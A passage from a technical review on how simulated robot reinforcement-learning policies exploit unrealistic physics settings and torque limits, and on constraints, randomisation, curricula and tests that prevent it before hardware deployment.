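The detector's flags need human review. On the can-and-basket task, engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events to be physically implausible, but on RoboLab and RoboDojo fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real. The cause is known only for RoboTwin. RoboDojo has false contacts that the team has not yet traced.

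The audit measured evaluation scores, but the same fault could distort training. A can ejected by the fault sometimes lands back in the basket and counts as a success, and reinforcement learning would reward the policy for it. None of the audited tasks involved walking, but a legged robot on stairs or other terrain made of small collision shapes might encounter the same fault, so anyone training in PhysX should check which version they are using. A useful test is to search the logs for deep contacts between bodies that were apart one step earlier and have barely moved.

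### What generous settings give a policy

Even when the engine works correctly, its settings can help the policy in ways that a real robot won't experience.

| Setting | Possible gain | Sign in a recording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft contact | A springy push from the floor | Feet sink into the floor, then the body rises faster than the legs extend | Stiffer contact and a shorter time step |
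| High ground friction | Harder starts, turns and stops | Large sideways forces with no slipping | Measured friction, varied in training |
| Bounce | Landing energy reused in the next jump | Feet rebound before the legs push | No bounce unless measurements support it |
| No self-collision | Shortcuts through the robot's own body | Limbs pass through each other | Collisions between all parts that can meet |
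| Large time step | Energy from numerical errors | Jitter, or more energy than the motors supplied | A shorter step |
| No delay | Impossibly fast corrections | Torque responds in the same step as a push | Measured delay, varied in training |
| Raised armature or damping | Steady joints without effort | Joints move more smoothly than the robot's do | Measured values and a shorter step |

**Soft contact and large time steps.** Abuelsamen notes that how far a loaded foot sinks into the floor depends on the chosen stiffness. A fast foot can sink further because it keeps moving until the next time step. At 2 m/s with a 5 ms time step, it can sink 10 mm before the engine responds. A long time step can also force the contact to be soft, since MuJoCo rejects contact time constants shorter than two time steps.

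Stiffening the contact without shortening the time step can make overlapping objects fly apart more often. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 poses, most of which made the two overlap. In MuJoCo, the can flew out in 5 per cent of cases with a contact time constant of 20 ms and in 42 per cent with 8 ms. In PhysX, it flew out in 91 per cent, and more solver iterations only made it leave faster. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 0.1 m/s stopped the can flying out. But a limit of 1 m/s, left on throughout new episodes, cut LingBot-VA's success on one basket task from 90 to 50 per cent, so such a limit can also disrupt ordinary contact.

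To test the time step, the engineer can halve it, keep the policy's decision rate the same and run the policy again. If the speed or jump height changes noticeably, the original step was too long. The engineer can also check the robot's energy. Between two moments in the air, its kinetic and potential energy shouldn't rise by more than the work its motors did, which is the sum of torque × joint speed × time step. For a 10 kg robot, 10 J of unexplained energy adds about 10 cm of height.

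**Bounce.** The energy check won't detect excessive bounce, because bounce returns energy that the robot already had. Physics engines often set bounce with a coefficient of restitution, e, which is the rebound speed divided by the impact speed. The rebound height is proportional to e². With an e of 0.5, a body dropped from 40 cm rebounds to 10 cm, and a hopping robot would get back a quarter of its landing energy without using its motors. Conversely, Bao and colleagues note that poorly tuned soft contacts can absorb energy that a real impact would not.

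**Ground friction.** A robot whose feet carry only its weight can accelerate horizontally at no more than μ × 9.8 m/s², where μ is the friction coefficient, so doubling μ from 0.5 to 1 doubles how hard it can start, stop or turn. To measure μ, the engineer can drag a weighted foot across the floor at a steady speed and divide the pulling force by the foot's total weight. Because floors vary, training should cover a range of values. Bao and colleagues describe ANYmal controllers whose developers measured the robot's main parameters and randomised friction heavily.

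Simulated friction can be too high even when the coefficient looks right. In *PGDG* (2026), two robot arms handled a cardboard object, and unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure on the real robots. *PGDG* attributes the slipping mostly to differences in friction and softness between simulation and reality. The real cardboard gave way at its surface and edges, which reduced its grip, but the simulated object was rigid.

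**Self-collision.** Turning off collisions between the robot's own parts speeds up simulation, particularly in versions of MuJoCo where the time spent on contacts depends on the number of possible rather than actual contacts. But it also lets a running robot swing one leg through the other. To check an existing policy, the engineer can replay its joint angles with self-collision on and count the overlaps. Neighbouring parts that overlap at a joint by design need an exception, or the engine will constantly push them apart. The simulated self-collisions also need testing, since Sims's jumpers launched themselves by knocking their own parts together.

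**Delay.** Delay can make a stable joint oscillate. If a PD controller receives the joint angle T seconds late, its spring term keeps pushing for a moment after it should have stopped. This subtracts roughly Kp × T from the joint's damping. With the Hound's gains (a Kp of 50 and a Kd of 1.0), a delay of 7.5 ms removes 0.375, more than a third of the controller's damping, and a delay of 20 ms removes all of it. Training without delay doesn't teach a policy to avoid movements that set off this oscillation.

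**Armature and damping.** Engineers sometimes raise these to stop a light joint from shaking in simulation. Suppose a joint has an inertia of 0.002 kg m² and a damping of 1 N m per rad/s, and the engine calculates the damping torque from the speed at the start of each step. Every step then multiplies the joint's speed by

1 − (time step × damping / inertia)

With a 5 ms step, this factor is −1.5, so the joint reverses and speeds up at every step. Adding 0.008 kg m² of armature changes the factor to 0.5, and the shaking stops. But the simulated joint then has five times its real inertia, so landings barely disturb it, and the policy learns torques that would make the real joint overshoot. A 1 ms step also gives a factor of 0.5 and keeps the correct inertia, but it requires five times as many steps.

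### When one excess hides another

Testing these settings one at a time can miss a loophole that needs two of them. Suppose a foot directly below the hip carries 200 N on a half-metre leg. The floor can resist a hip torque of μ × 200 N × 0.5 m before the foot slips, and the motor can supply torque only up to its limit. The usable torque is the smaller of the two:

| Friction coefficient | Torque limit of 60 N m | Torque limit of 100 N m |
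|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 N m | 30 N m |
| 0.6 | 60 N m | 60 N m |
| 1.0 | 60 N m | 100 N m |

If the real friction coefficient is 0.6 and the real torque limit is 60 N m, raising either one alone does not let the robot push harder in this posture, but raising both increases its push by 67 per cent. An engineer who starts from the correct values and raises one setting at a time would conclude that neither affects the push.

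Correcting only one setting can hide the other error. Suppose friction and the torque limit are both too high, and the engineer lowers only friction, to 0.6. The hip torque falls to 60 N m and the logs look realistic, but the torque limit is still 100 N m. When the foot carries 400 N during a hard push, the floor can resist 120 N m, so the policy can use the full 100 N m, including torque the real motor can't produce.

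Extra damping can also hide surplus torque. In the invented example from earlier, constant limits give the simulated joint 60 N m at 15 rad/s, while the real joint has 25 N m. Added damping of 2.3 N m per rad/s absorbs about 35 N m at that speed, so the simulated joint seems about right. If somebody later restores the correct damping, the simulated robot gains torque that the real one lacks, and people may blame the more accurate damping for the mismatch.

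In manipulation, an object that moves too easily can hide a policy's dependence on friction. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-IKEA*, tested a scripted gripper that pinched drawer handles and pulled. In simulation, it opened every drawer at the lowest resistance and none at the highest. Simplified collision shapes filled in the holes in the handles, and policies trained with them learned to pinch and pull. With accurate shapes, a policy learned to hook a finger through the handle, which doesn't depend on friction. Xu and colleagues don't report success rates for the learned policies or test them on a real robot, but the scripted results show that a pinch grip can succeed on an easy drawer and fail on a stiffer one.

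## Training a policy to stay within the limits

Correct limits in the simulator stop a policy from learning movements that need more torque than the motors can produce. The policy can still learn to run the motors at those limits, which leaves little torque for recovering from a stumble. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated sprinting humanoid 50 backward and 50 sideways pushes. It recovered from all of them at 5.5 m/s, but from only 56 per cent of the backward pushes and 72 per cent of the sideways pushes at 6.5 m/s. They attribute the difference to a shortage of torque.

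The simplest way to keep torque in reserve is to train with a lower torque cap. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps each joint at 10 N m for walking and allows the motors' full torque only for jumping. A policy can also be trained to respect limits that a simulator can't impose directly. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) gives the example of the force between foot and ground. That force results from the motion, so the policy has to learn motions that keep it small.

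### The price of a penalty

Many reward functions subtract points for torque:

penalty = k × (τ₁² + τ₂² + …)

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh et al., 2023) uses this form and makes k inversely proportional to the robot's mass, since a heavier robot needs more torque for the same movement. The squared penalty encourages efficient movement, but it also discourages torque that the motors can easily supply. An alternative is to penalise only torque above a threshold.

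Neither form can replace a limit, because a penalty only sets a price. Suppose a simulator wrongly allows a joint 100 N m, and the engineer tries to hold it to its real 60 N m with a penalty of k × (τ − 60)² on anything above that. Each extra newton metre makes the robot faster and earns a points. The policy gains from adding torque until the next newton metre costs as much as it earns, which happens at

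τ = 60 + a / (2k)

| Reward per extra N m (a) | Torque used, k = 0.001 | Torque used, k = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70 N m | 65 N m |
| 0.06 | 90 N m | 75 N m |

Doubling the penalty weight k halves the excess torque, but no increase in k eliminates it. Tripling the reward for speed triples the excess, so if an engineer tunes k for walking and later raises the speed reward for running, the policy will exceed the limit by more at the same k.

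With a penalty proportional to the excess torque, the policy uses no excess if the penalty for each extra newton metre is greater than the reward it brings, and goes all the way to 100 N m if the penalty is smaller. To hold the limit, the engineer has to set the penalty above the most reward that an extra newton metre could ever bring in the task, for instance at take-off or during a stumble. A penalty that large may also teach an untrained policy to stand still.

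*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with penalties on jerky motion. As the terrain gets harder, the rewards for following commands outweigh the fixed penalties, and the motion becomes rougher. Huang and colleagues penalised torque above 90 per cent of the limit (80 per cent for one of the hip joints). The hips and knees still ran at about 99 per cent, and the simulator's own limit kept them below 100.

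### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the quantity to maximise from the conditions the policy must meet:

maximise J(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every constraint k

J is the expected total reward, C_k is the expected total cost on constraint k, and d_k is the highest C_k the engineer will accept. At each step, Kim and colleagues assign a cost of 1/n for each joint whose torque is outside its range, where n is the number of joints. The average cost per step is then the fraction of torque readings outside the range.

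The threshold therefore limits how often violations happen, but not when. With 12 joints and 50 decisions a second, a threshold of 1 per cent allows six violations a second, and a jumping policy could use them all at take-off, when extra torque is most useful. Kim and colleagues set the torque threshold close to zero rather than at zero, because a policy that explores at random can hardly ever meet a threshold of exactly zero.

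To enforce the constraints, they add a term to the training objective for each one:

log(d_k − C_k) / t

This term falls without limit as the cost approaches the threshold, and the constant t sets how steeply. An untrained policy violates most constraints, which would leave the logarithm undefined, so the threshold starts loose. Each update sets the threshold to the larger of d_k and a value slightly above the policy's current cost, so it tightens as the policy improves. The team trained policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot this way, and had to retune only one reward coefficient between robots.

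Kim and colleagues point out that the allowed ranges can come straight from the robot's description file. That saves work, but the file's limits are constant, so a constraint based on them would permit the same impossible combinations of torque and speed as a simulator that uses them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), on the two-legged robot Bolt, also constrains torque and speed separately. A better constraint compares the torque with the motor's real limit at the joint's current speed.

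If the simulator clips torque to 60 N m, a constraint that forbids applied torque above 60 N m can never be violated. The constraint should use the torque that the controller commanded before clipping, or a threshold below the limit, such as 54 N m.

### Constraints as terminations

An older and simpler approach ends the episode as soon as the robot does something forbidden, so it loses all later reward. This works for falls, but with dozens of constraints an untrained robot always breaks at least one and never collects enough reward to learn from.

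Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), replace the certain ending with a probability:

δ = p × clip(violation / largest recent violation, 0, 1)

The violation is the amount by which the torque exceeds its limit, and p is the highest probability the engineer allows. If there are several constraints, the algorithm uses the largest δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, but the algorithm multiplies the robot's reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ.

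The robot, the small four-legged Solo-12, had a torque limit of 3 N m. Suppose a joint uses 3.6 N m, which is 0.6 N m over the limit. If the largest recent violation was 1.2 N m and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5 per cent of its future reward. After ten such steps, it keeps 26 per cent.

This is still a penalty, but it takes a share of the future reward rather than a fixed number of points, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't weaken it. With a δ of 0.125, a violation is worthwhile only if it raises the remaining reward by more than 14 per cent. That can happen, so the simulator still needs its torque limit.

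Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each:

| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint above 3 N m |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, an earlier constrained method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT with p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| Ending at any violation | 0 | – |

The version that worked set p to 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls. For torque and the other constraints, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore before it had to comply more strictly.

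On the real Solo-12, the policy crossed stairs, a slope and a platform in 79 per cent of 160 attempts, and a joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A second policy, which also treated following the commanded speed as a constraint, succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 per cent of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra torque.

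*SoloParkour* (2024) later adjusted the formula by taking the square root of each violation, so that one extreme value has less influence on the scale. A violation 1 per cent as large as the maximum then gets 10 per cent of the maximum probability.

Panchal and colleagues apply the pressure before the policy reaches the limit. In their method, δ starts to rise at 70 per cent of it:

δ = p × (1 − (1 − u)²), where u = (torque / limit − 0.7) / 0.3

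When p is 0.25, a joint at 85 per cent of its limit has a δ of 0.19, and δ rises further towards 1 once the joint exceeds the limit. The limits were set from the recorded motion of an earlier policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, at 20 N m for the legs and waist and 4 N m for the arms. These are much lower than the motors' real limits, which suits walking but would rule out a flip.

With the method, the G1's arm commands were 2.5 times smoother than those of a policy trained with smoothness rewards. The early pressure may have contributed little, though, because in simulation the arm commands changed at 0.65 rad/s with it and 0.83 rad/s without it, with a spread of about 0.3 in each case. These results measure smoothness, so they are only indirect evidence about torque.

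Terminations can interfere with ordinary penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that multiplying the reward by 1 − δ also shrinks any penalty inside it. A violation with a δ of 0.25 turns a penalty of −2 into −1.5, and one with a δ of 1 removes it. When the total reward is negative, the policy benefits from ending the episode. Huang and colleagues' policy ended episodes early for this reason until they made the part of the reward that scores running style non-negative.

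The remedy is to turn each penalty into a small positive reward that shrinks as the torque grows, such as exp(−(τ/τ₀)²), where τ₀ sets the scale. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work in lunar gravity. Constraints cut the time the robot spent beyond its soft limits by up to a factor of ten.

### Exact limits on the command

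Some methods guarantee that the commanded torques stay within the limits. *RAYEN* (2023) adds a final layer that converts any set of torques into one that meets every limit. In a test on a walking policy, the limits included a maximum for each joint and a cap on the weighted sum of squared torques, which restricts heating. Like clipping, the layer has to come after the joint controller.

A filter can also correct a finished policy's commands on the robot. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested one on a policy that broke torque limits about three times a second in simulation. On the real robot, the same policy broke limits ten times a second, mostly torque limits. With the filter, the violations disappeared in simulation, and only joint-speed violations remained on the robot.

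A low rate of torque limit violations in simulation is weak evidence of a low rate on hardware. A filter changes how the robot responds to the policy, so including it in training seems wise if it will intervene often.

### Randomising motor strength

Constraints assume that the engineer knows the limit. Domain randomisation allows for error in it by giving each simulated robot slightly different motors, usually by multiplying the torque by a random factor s:

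torque = s × commanded torque

A typical range for s is 0.8 to 1.2, but its effect depends on when the simulator multiplies by it. If the simulator multiplies after clipping to 60 N m, some robots get limits of up to 72 N m, and about half of the simulated robots are stronger than the real one. If it multiplies before clipping, every robot has the same 60 N m limit, and only the response to smaller commands varies. To randomise the limit itself, the engineer should multiply the limit by s and choose the range so that the highest limit equals the torque of the strongest motor consistent with the measurements.

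Scaling the torque limit by a single factor also misrepresents a weak battery. At 15 rad/s, a 10 per cent drop in voltage reduces the torque of the invented joint from earlier by 40 per cent, but multiplying the limit by 0.9 reduces it by only 10 per cent. Randomising the voltage, and calculating stall torque and no-load speed from it, gives the right loss at every speed.

Training maximises the average reward over all the simulated robots, so a policy may fail on the weakest tenth if it gains enough on the others. This failure may not show in the average, so the engineer should look at the results for the weakest robots separately.

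### Random torque disturbances

A simulator can get many things wrong besides strength. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the equation of motion and shows that changing any of its parameters has the same effect as adding some torque at the joints. A heavier leg, for instance, behaves like the original leg with an extra torque resisting its acceleration. Ordinary randomisation can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's parameters allow. For example, a simulator without springs in its joints can't produce a springy joint, however widely the engineer varies the other settings.

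Their method adds the torque directly:

torque = commanded torque + 50 N m × tanh(network(state))

The disturbance comes from a small, untrained neural network, and the simulator draws new random weights for it at the start of each episode. Because the network's output depends on the robot's state, the disturbance acts like a consistent fault, such as a joint that always sticks in one position, whereas plain noise would tend to average out. The network outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, on the assumption that a robot at rest in its default pose matches the simulation well. Random forces of up to 80 N also act on the body. Only half of the simulated robots receive disturbances, because the policy otherwise struggles to learn a proper gait.

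The team tested this on TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid with 100:1 harmonic drives. They compared it with ordinary randomisation and with random force injection, an earlier method that adds random offsets and noise to the torques. The table gives the average speeds in simulation when the command was 0.8 m/s:

| Condition | Ordinary randomisation | Random force injection | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
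| No added mismatch | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of the randomised range | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

Ordinary randomisation did badly in this test even before the team added a mismatch, so its low speeds in the other rows don't come only from a lack of robustness. The results with springs are more informative, because none of the methods had simulated springs in training. Even the best policy lost more than half its speed with them.

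On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on a laboratory floor. The team then fitted different feet, which added 3 kg each, and put extra batteries on the body. With these changes, the robot had to cross a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, random force injection gave mixed results, and every policy trained with random networks crossed the mat. The team trained only about three policies per method, but the difference was consistent.

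The disturbances don't replace a torque-speed limit. They are as likely to help a joint as to hinder it, so on average the simulated motor is as strong as it was without them, and they don't train the policy to account for the drop in available torque at high speed.

### Current feedback on the HRP-5P

A policy can also receive measurements from its motors. Singh, Xie and colleagues tried this in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), using the HRP-5P, a 105 kg humanoid whose motors often failed to produce the commanded torque. They suspected back-EMF, and listed battery voltage, cable resistance and a badly tuned current controller as other possible causes.

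They reproduced the fault in simulation with one extra term:

applied torque = commanded torque − k × joint speed

Every tenth of a second, the team drew a new random k for each joint from between 5 and 40 N m per rad/s, a range they chose by comparing the simulation with the robot's logs. At 2 rad/s, a joint loses between 10 and 80 N m of torque. This loss has the same form as joint damping and is a rough substitute for back-EMF, which reduces a well-controlled motor's torque only once the controller reaches its voltage limit.

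The policy also received the torque applied at the previous step. On the robot, the team estimated this from the motor current. They trained three policies:

| Policy | Poor torque tracking in training | Current feedback | Behaviour on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | The feet hit each other as the swinging leg landed |
| B | Yes | No | The feet still collided, and the leg swung too fast |
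| C | Yes | Yes | Stable walking for several metres, turning, and stepping over uneven ground |

The team retrained policy A to keep its feet further apart. This stopped the collisions, but the torque in some joints became unstable and the joints made an audible noise. Policy B had looked robust in simulation, but preparing it for a varying fault it could not sense was not enough. Policy C also crossed a 3 cm stack of carpet tiles in both trials, while a conventional controller fell on a 2.4 cm stack.

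The comparison doesn't include a policy with current feedback but without simulated tracking errors, so it can't fully separate the effects of the two. The results are also descriptions of a few runs, with no counts of falls.

Engineers now have more direct options, including measured torque-speed limits, learned actuator models and reprogrammed motor drives. Cha and colleagues' policies for TOCABI, a robot of about the same size, receive no current measurement. They use a network with a memory of recent observations, so they can detect from the motion that a joint is responding weakly. Current feedback still seems worth trying on a robot with poor torque control, since most motor drives already measure current.

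### Starting with strong motors

Realistic limits can make a skill harder to discover. In a 2019 thesis, Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the torque limits of simulated walkers by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports that rewards rose with higher limits, that training got stuck in poor solutions more often with lower ones, and that below some threshold the character didn't learn to walk at all. The paper suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them during training.

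Tao, Gou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Get Up*, tested such a strong-to-weak curriculum on an animated human figure that had to stand up after a fall. With its limits fixed at 40, 50 or 60 per cent of their default values, the figure usually failed to learn. With the curriculum, it learned at full strength first, and its limits then fell in stages:

limit at stage i = βⁱ × default limit

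Here β is a number slightly below 1. The limits also varied a little between episodes, which made the change from one stage to the next less abrupt. A new stage began once the figure's worst score over several test episodes passed a threshold. The curriculum ended when a stage took too long, typically 1.5 times as long as the one before. Over ten runs, the final limit averaged just below 60 per cent, a level at which training from scratch usually failed. Penalising energy use without the curriculum had almost no effect on the motion.

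A low torque limit can prevent a policy from finding a movement that it could perform within that limit. Allowing extra torque early in training is not simulator exploitation, provided that the last part of training and every test that counts use the real limits.

The stopping rule in the animation work would not meet this condition on a robot, because it lets the curriculum end wherever progress stalls. A robot needs a fixed end point, for example

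limit at stage i = real limit × max(1, 1.5 × 0.95ⁱ)

The simulated torque limit starts at 150 per cent of the real limit and reaches the real limit at stage eight, where training should continue until the policy stops improving. If the process stalls at 110 per cent, the resulting policy is trained for a robot with stronger joints than the real one.

The curriculum may stall by chance. The figure tended to settle on one way of getting up and then refine it, and different runs ended with quite different torque limits. A policy that learns a violent movement while the limits are high may have no gradual route to a gentler one, so it makes sense to repeat the curriculum several times before concluding that the task is too hard for the motors.

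### How wide to randomise

Once the policy trains at the real limits, randomising around them reduces its performance. Without information about its motors' strength, it has to use movements that work across the whole range. The invented 10 kg robot from earlier jumps 0.41 m when its legs push with 300 N. If a jump must also succeed on simulated robots with 90 per cent of that force, the target height can be at most 0.35 m. At 70 per cent, the maximum drops to 0.23 m, so the real robot loses nearly half its jump height to allow for a weakness it may not have. A policy with memory or current feedback can recover some of the loss by adapting to the motors it has.

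Cha and colleagues trained walking policies with narrow, medium and wide randomisation, varying the motors' torque constant by up to 10, 20 and 30 per cent either way. The errors in forward speed were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.27 m/s respectively. The wide range made the policy cautious, as expected, but the narrow range produced the largest error. Friction, mass, delay and other settings varied along with the torque constant, so the result doesn't establish the best range for the torque constant alone.

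Measurements are a better basis for the range than convention. Suppose six actuators of the same type produce peak torques of 57, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 N m on a test stand. The mean is 59.5 N m and the standard deviation is about 1.9 N m, so a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean is roughly 56 to 63 N m. The usual range of 20 per cent either side would be 48 to 71 N m. Since no motor exceeded 62 N m, the upper end of the range should be 62 N m. Six motors are a small sample, so it is reasonable to extend the lower end by a few newton metres.

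That range should cover only differences between motors and measurement error. Effects with a known cause, such as battery sag and heating, belong in the actuator model, so that torque drops when they occur. Singh and colleagues followed a similar principle on the HRP-5P. They varied static friction from 2 to 8 N m, a range based on earlier measurements, varied each link's mass by only 5 per cent, and left most other settings alone.

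## Testing a policy for dependence on unrealistic physics

Measured limits and careful randomisation make a policy less likely to depend on torque the robot can't produce. They can't rule it out, because a measurement may be wrong and the simulator leaves out some of the robot's limits. The tests below start with the easiest to run and move to the robot only after the policy has passed in simulation.

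| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| 1. Plot every commanded torque and speed pair against the measured envelope | Fewer than 1% of commands lie outside it, even in the hardest phase of the movement |
| 2. Re-run the policy with the voltage 10% lower | Success drops by no more than 5 percentage points |
| 3. Sweep the torque limit down | Success stays at 95% or more down to 80% of the real limit |
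| 4. Run the policy in a second simulator | Success within 5 points of the first, with similar peak torques |
| 5. Calculate heating and structural loads | Both below the manufacturer's continuous ratings |
| 6. Run the robot on a tether at low speed | Delivered torque within 10% of the command, with no oscillation or faults |
| 7. Raise the demands in steps | Ten successes in a row before each increase |
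| 8. Run for as long as the real job lasts | Hottest motor at least 10 °C below shutdown, on a full and a nearly empty battery |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a robot that is heavy or works near people needs stricter ones. The policy gets no further training during or between tests.

### Plotting the simulation logs

The plot for the first test has a point for each joint at every physics step, with the measured envelope drawn over the points. It should use the torque the controller commanded before clipping, because after clipping every point lies inside the envelope, however large the commands were.

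The plot also has to distinguish driving from braking, because at 15 rad/s the invented joint from earlier can produce 40 N m when braking but not when driving. The tester should count violations separately for the hardest phase of the movement, because a low average violation rate over the whole run can hide a torque shortage at take-off.

Plotting each joint separately shows which joints carry the most load. In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for a 10 kg humanoid that swings from bar to bar on hooks. They then examined three heavily loaded arm joints more closely, comparing the policy with and without a rule that kept its target angles within the joints' measured range. Both versions completed the task in simulation, but without the rule the simulator could produce different torques for nearly the same joint position, and this behaviour did not carry over to the real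 controller.

Success rates also didn't show the main difference between two methods in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025). The paper's safety score counts excessive torques and joint angles, with adjustable weights for brief peaks and prolonged violations. An earlier method got the simulated robot up about as often as the new one, but its safety and smoothness scores were much worse. The researchers considered its motions too unstable to try on the real robot.

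### Running the policy with less torque

The second test measures how well the policy performs under stricter limits than those in training. If the policy trained without a torque-speed envelope, the measured envelope is already stricter, as in Shin and colleagues' re-evaluation of the Hound. Otherwise, the tester can lower the voltage or the torque cap.

*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this kind for the arm of a Unitree G1. Before any hardware trial, the team ran the finished policy in MuJoCo with tighter torque limits of 25 N m for the larger joints and 5 N m for two wrist joints. They also varied the stiffness of the joint controller. Raising it from 30 to 400 increased torque saturation and energy use roughly eightfold, so they chose 50 for the robot, which did not reduce the success rate. Part of the performance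 loss remained at every stiffness. The team attributes it to training the policy as if the joints followed speed commands instantly and exactly.

A torque-limit sweep repeats the test at a series of limits to find where performance fails. In this invented example, a robot has to run at 4 m/s for 20 seconds. Policy A was trained with the measured limits and policy B with limits 50 per cent higher. Each percentage comes from 200 simulated runs.

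| Torque limit, relative to the real one | Policy A succeeds | Policy B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 150% | 99% | 99% |
| 120% | 99% | 93% |
| 100% | 99% | 71% |
| 90% | 98% | 38% |
| 80% | 95% | 12% |
| 70% | 74% | 3% |

Policy B depends on torque that the robot lacks. It succeeds in 99 per cent of runs under its training limits but in only 71 per cent under the real ones, so it should not go on the robot. Policy A does no better with a higher limit, and it starts to fail when the limit is lowered to between 80 and 70 per cent. The drop in success from 99 to 98 per cent could be chance, because with 200 runs the uncertainty at these success rates is up to about 3 points.

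Scaling the torque limit understates the effect of a weak battery at high speed, so a second sweep should vary the voltage. For the invented joint, the results might be:

| Voltage | Driving torque available at 15 rad/s | Policy A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 N m | 99% |
| 95% | 20 N m | 97% |
| 90% | 15 N m | 86% |
| 85% | 10 N m | 52% |

Policy A passes the torque-limit sweep but fails the low-voltage test, with a drop of 13 points. It needs either more training with varied voltage or a lower top speed on a weak battery.

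If performance breaks down at some limit in the sweep, that result applies only to the policy tested, because retraining at the lower limit may fix it. The choice of joints also matters. Xiong and colleagues swept the torque limit of their robot's hips, because the hips moved most among the leg joints. With a limit of 1 N m, the robot could not cross the bars. Success rose sharply once the hips had a little torque and only gradually after that, and the hips never came near their hardware limit of 16 N m. The real robot completed 26 of 28 individual swings under normal conditions but only three of five full sequences of eight. Most failures in long sequences came after the shoulder motors had heated up and lost torque, which a sweep of the hips alone could not have predicted.

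The tester can also keep the torque limit fixed and make the task harder. For the jumping robot with motors capped at 18 N m, *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* reports 200 simulated jumps with targets from 0.5 to 1.2 m. Overall, 91 per cent of the jumps succeeded, and every jump up to 1.1 m came within 10 cm of its target. Reassuringly, performance declined only above 1.1 m, where the motors reached their torque limit.

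### Running the policy in a second simulator

A sim-to-sim test takes a policy trained in one simulator and runs it in another, usually with a different physics engine. If the policy relies on an error in the first engine's contact or integration method, it will probably do worse in the second.

*UniLab* (2026), a robot-learning framework, trains policies in two physics engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and tests each policy in both without retraining. The scoring uses the reward weights from each policy's training, so a change in score comes from the change of simulator. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent for ordinary locomotion, a dance and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run.

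When a policy behaves differently in two simulators, the policy may not be at fault. *Residual MPC* (2025) combined a conventional controller with a learned correction for the MIT Humanoid. Before using the robot, the researchers tested the combination in their own simulator, which models contact more accurately. They saw large discrepancies even with the conventional controller alone, so exploitation by the learned part can't explain them. It is therefore useful to run a conventional controller in both simulators for comparison. If its behaviour changes as much as the policy's, the tester should examine the simulators first, perhaps with a search for false contacts like SIMUGUARD's.

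The test can also catch software mistakes, such as joints in the wrong order. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) uses the same observation and control code in its sim-to-sim check and on the robot. Chen and colleagues test first in MuJoCo and then in Webots, where they use the deployment system's robot model and software interface.

Two simulators that share an incorrect robot file will agree with each other. If the file sets a knee's torque limit at 100 N m but the real motor produces only 60 N m, a policy that jumps with 100 N m will probably succeed in both simulators. Their agreement will make the jump look more credible than it is.

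Robot description files are not reliable enough to skip this check. *Understanding URDF* (Tola and Corke, 2023) covers a collection of 322 of them. Sixty robots had files from more than one source, and for 11 of those robots the files disagreed about where the same joint angles place the robot's parts. Some sources also shared identical shape files, which makes an error's origin hard to trace. The standard parser rejected 11 of the 322 files for errors that included missing torque and speed limits. A parser can't detect a limit that is present but wrong, and Tola and Corke did not compare torque limits with real motors.

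The team should therefore set the second simulator's torque limits, friction and armature separately, using the measurements. Better still, the team can compare the second simulator with the robot before relying on it, as the developers in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) did with their MuJoCo model. Even then, both simulators may leave out the same effect. Hu and colleagues' test in Webots, for example, failed to reveal the static friction problem.

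### Heat and broken arm links

Most simulators don't model motor temperature or the strength of the robot's structure. *FALCON* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that carried over 3 kg in each hand while walking in MuJoCo with realistic torque clipping. On the real robot, the wrist motors overheated quickly and the same policy struggled with more than 2 kg per arm. Pulling a cart worked because it needed only short bursts of torque.

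Simulation logs are enough for a first estimate of heating. Because heat grows with the square of torque, the figure to compare with the motor's continuous rating is the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared torque. Suppose a joint uses 60 N m for a fifth of the time and 10 N m for the rest:

RMS torque = √(0.2 × 60² + 0.8 × 10²) = 28 N m

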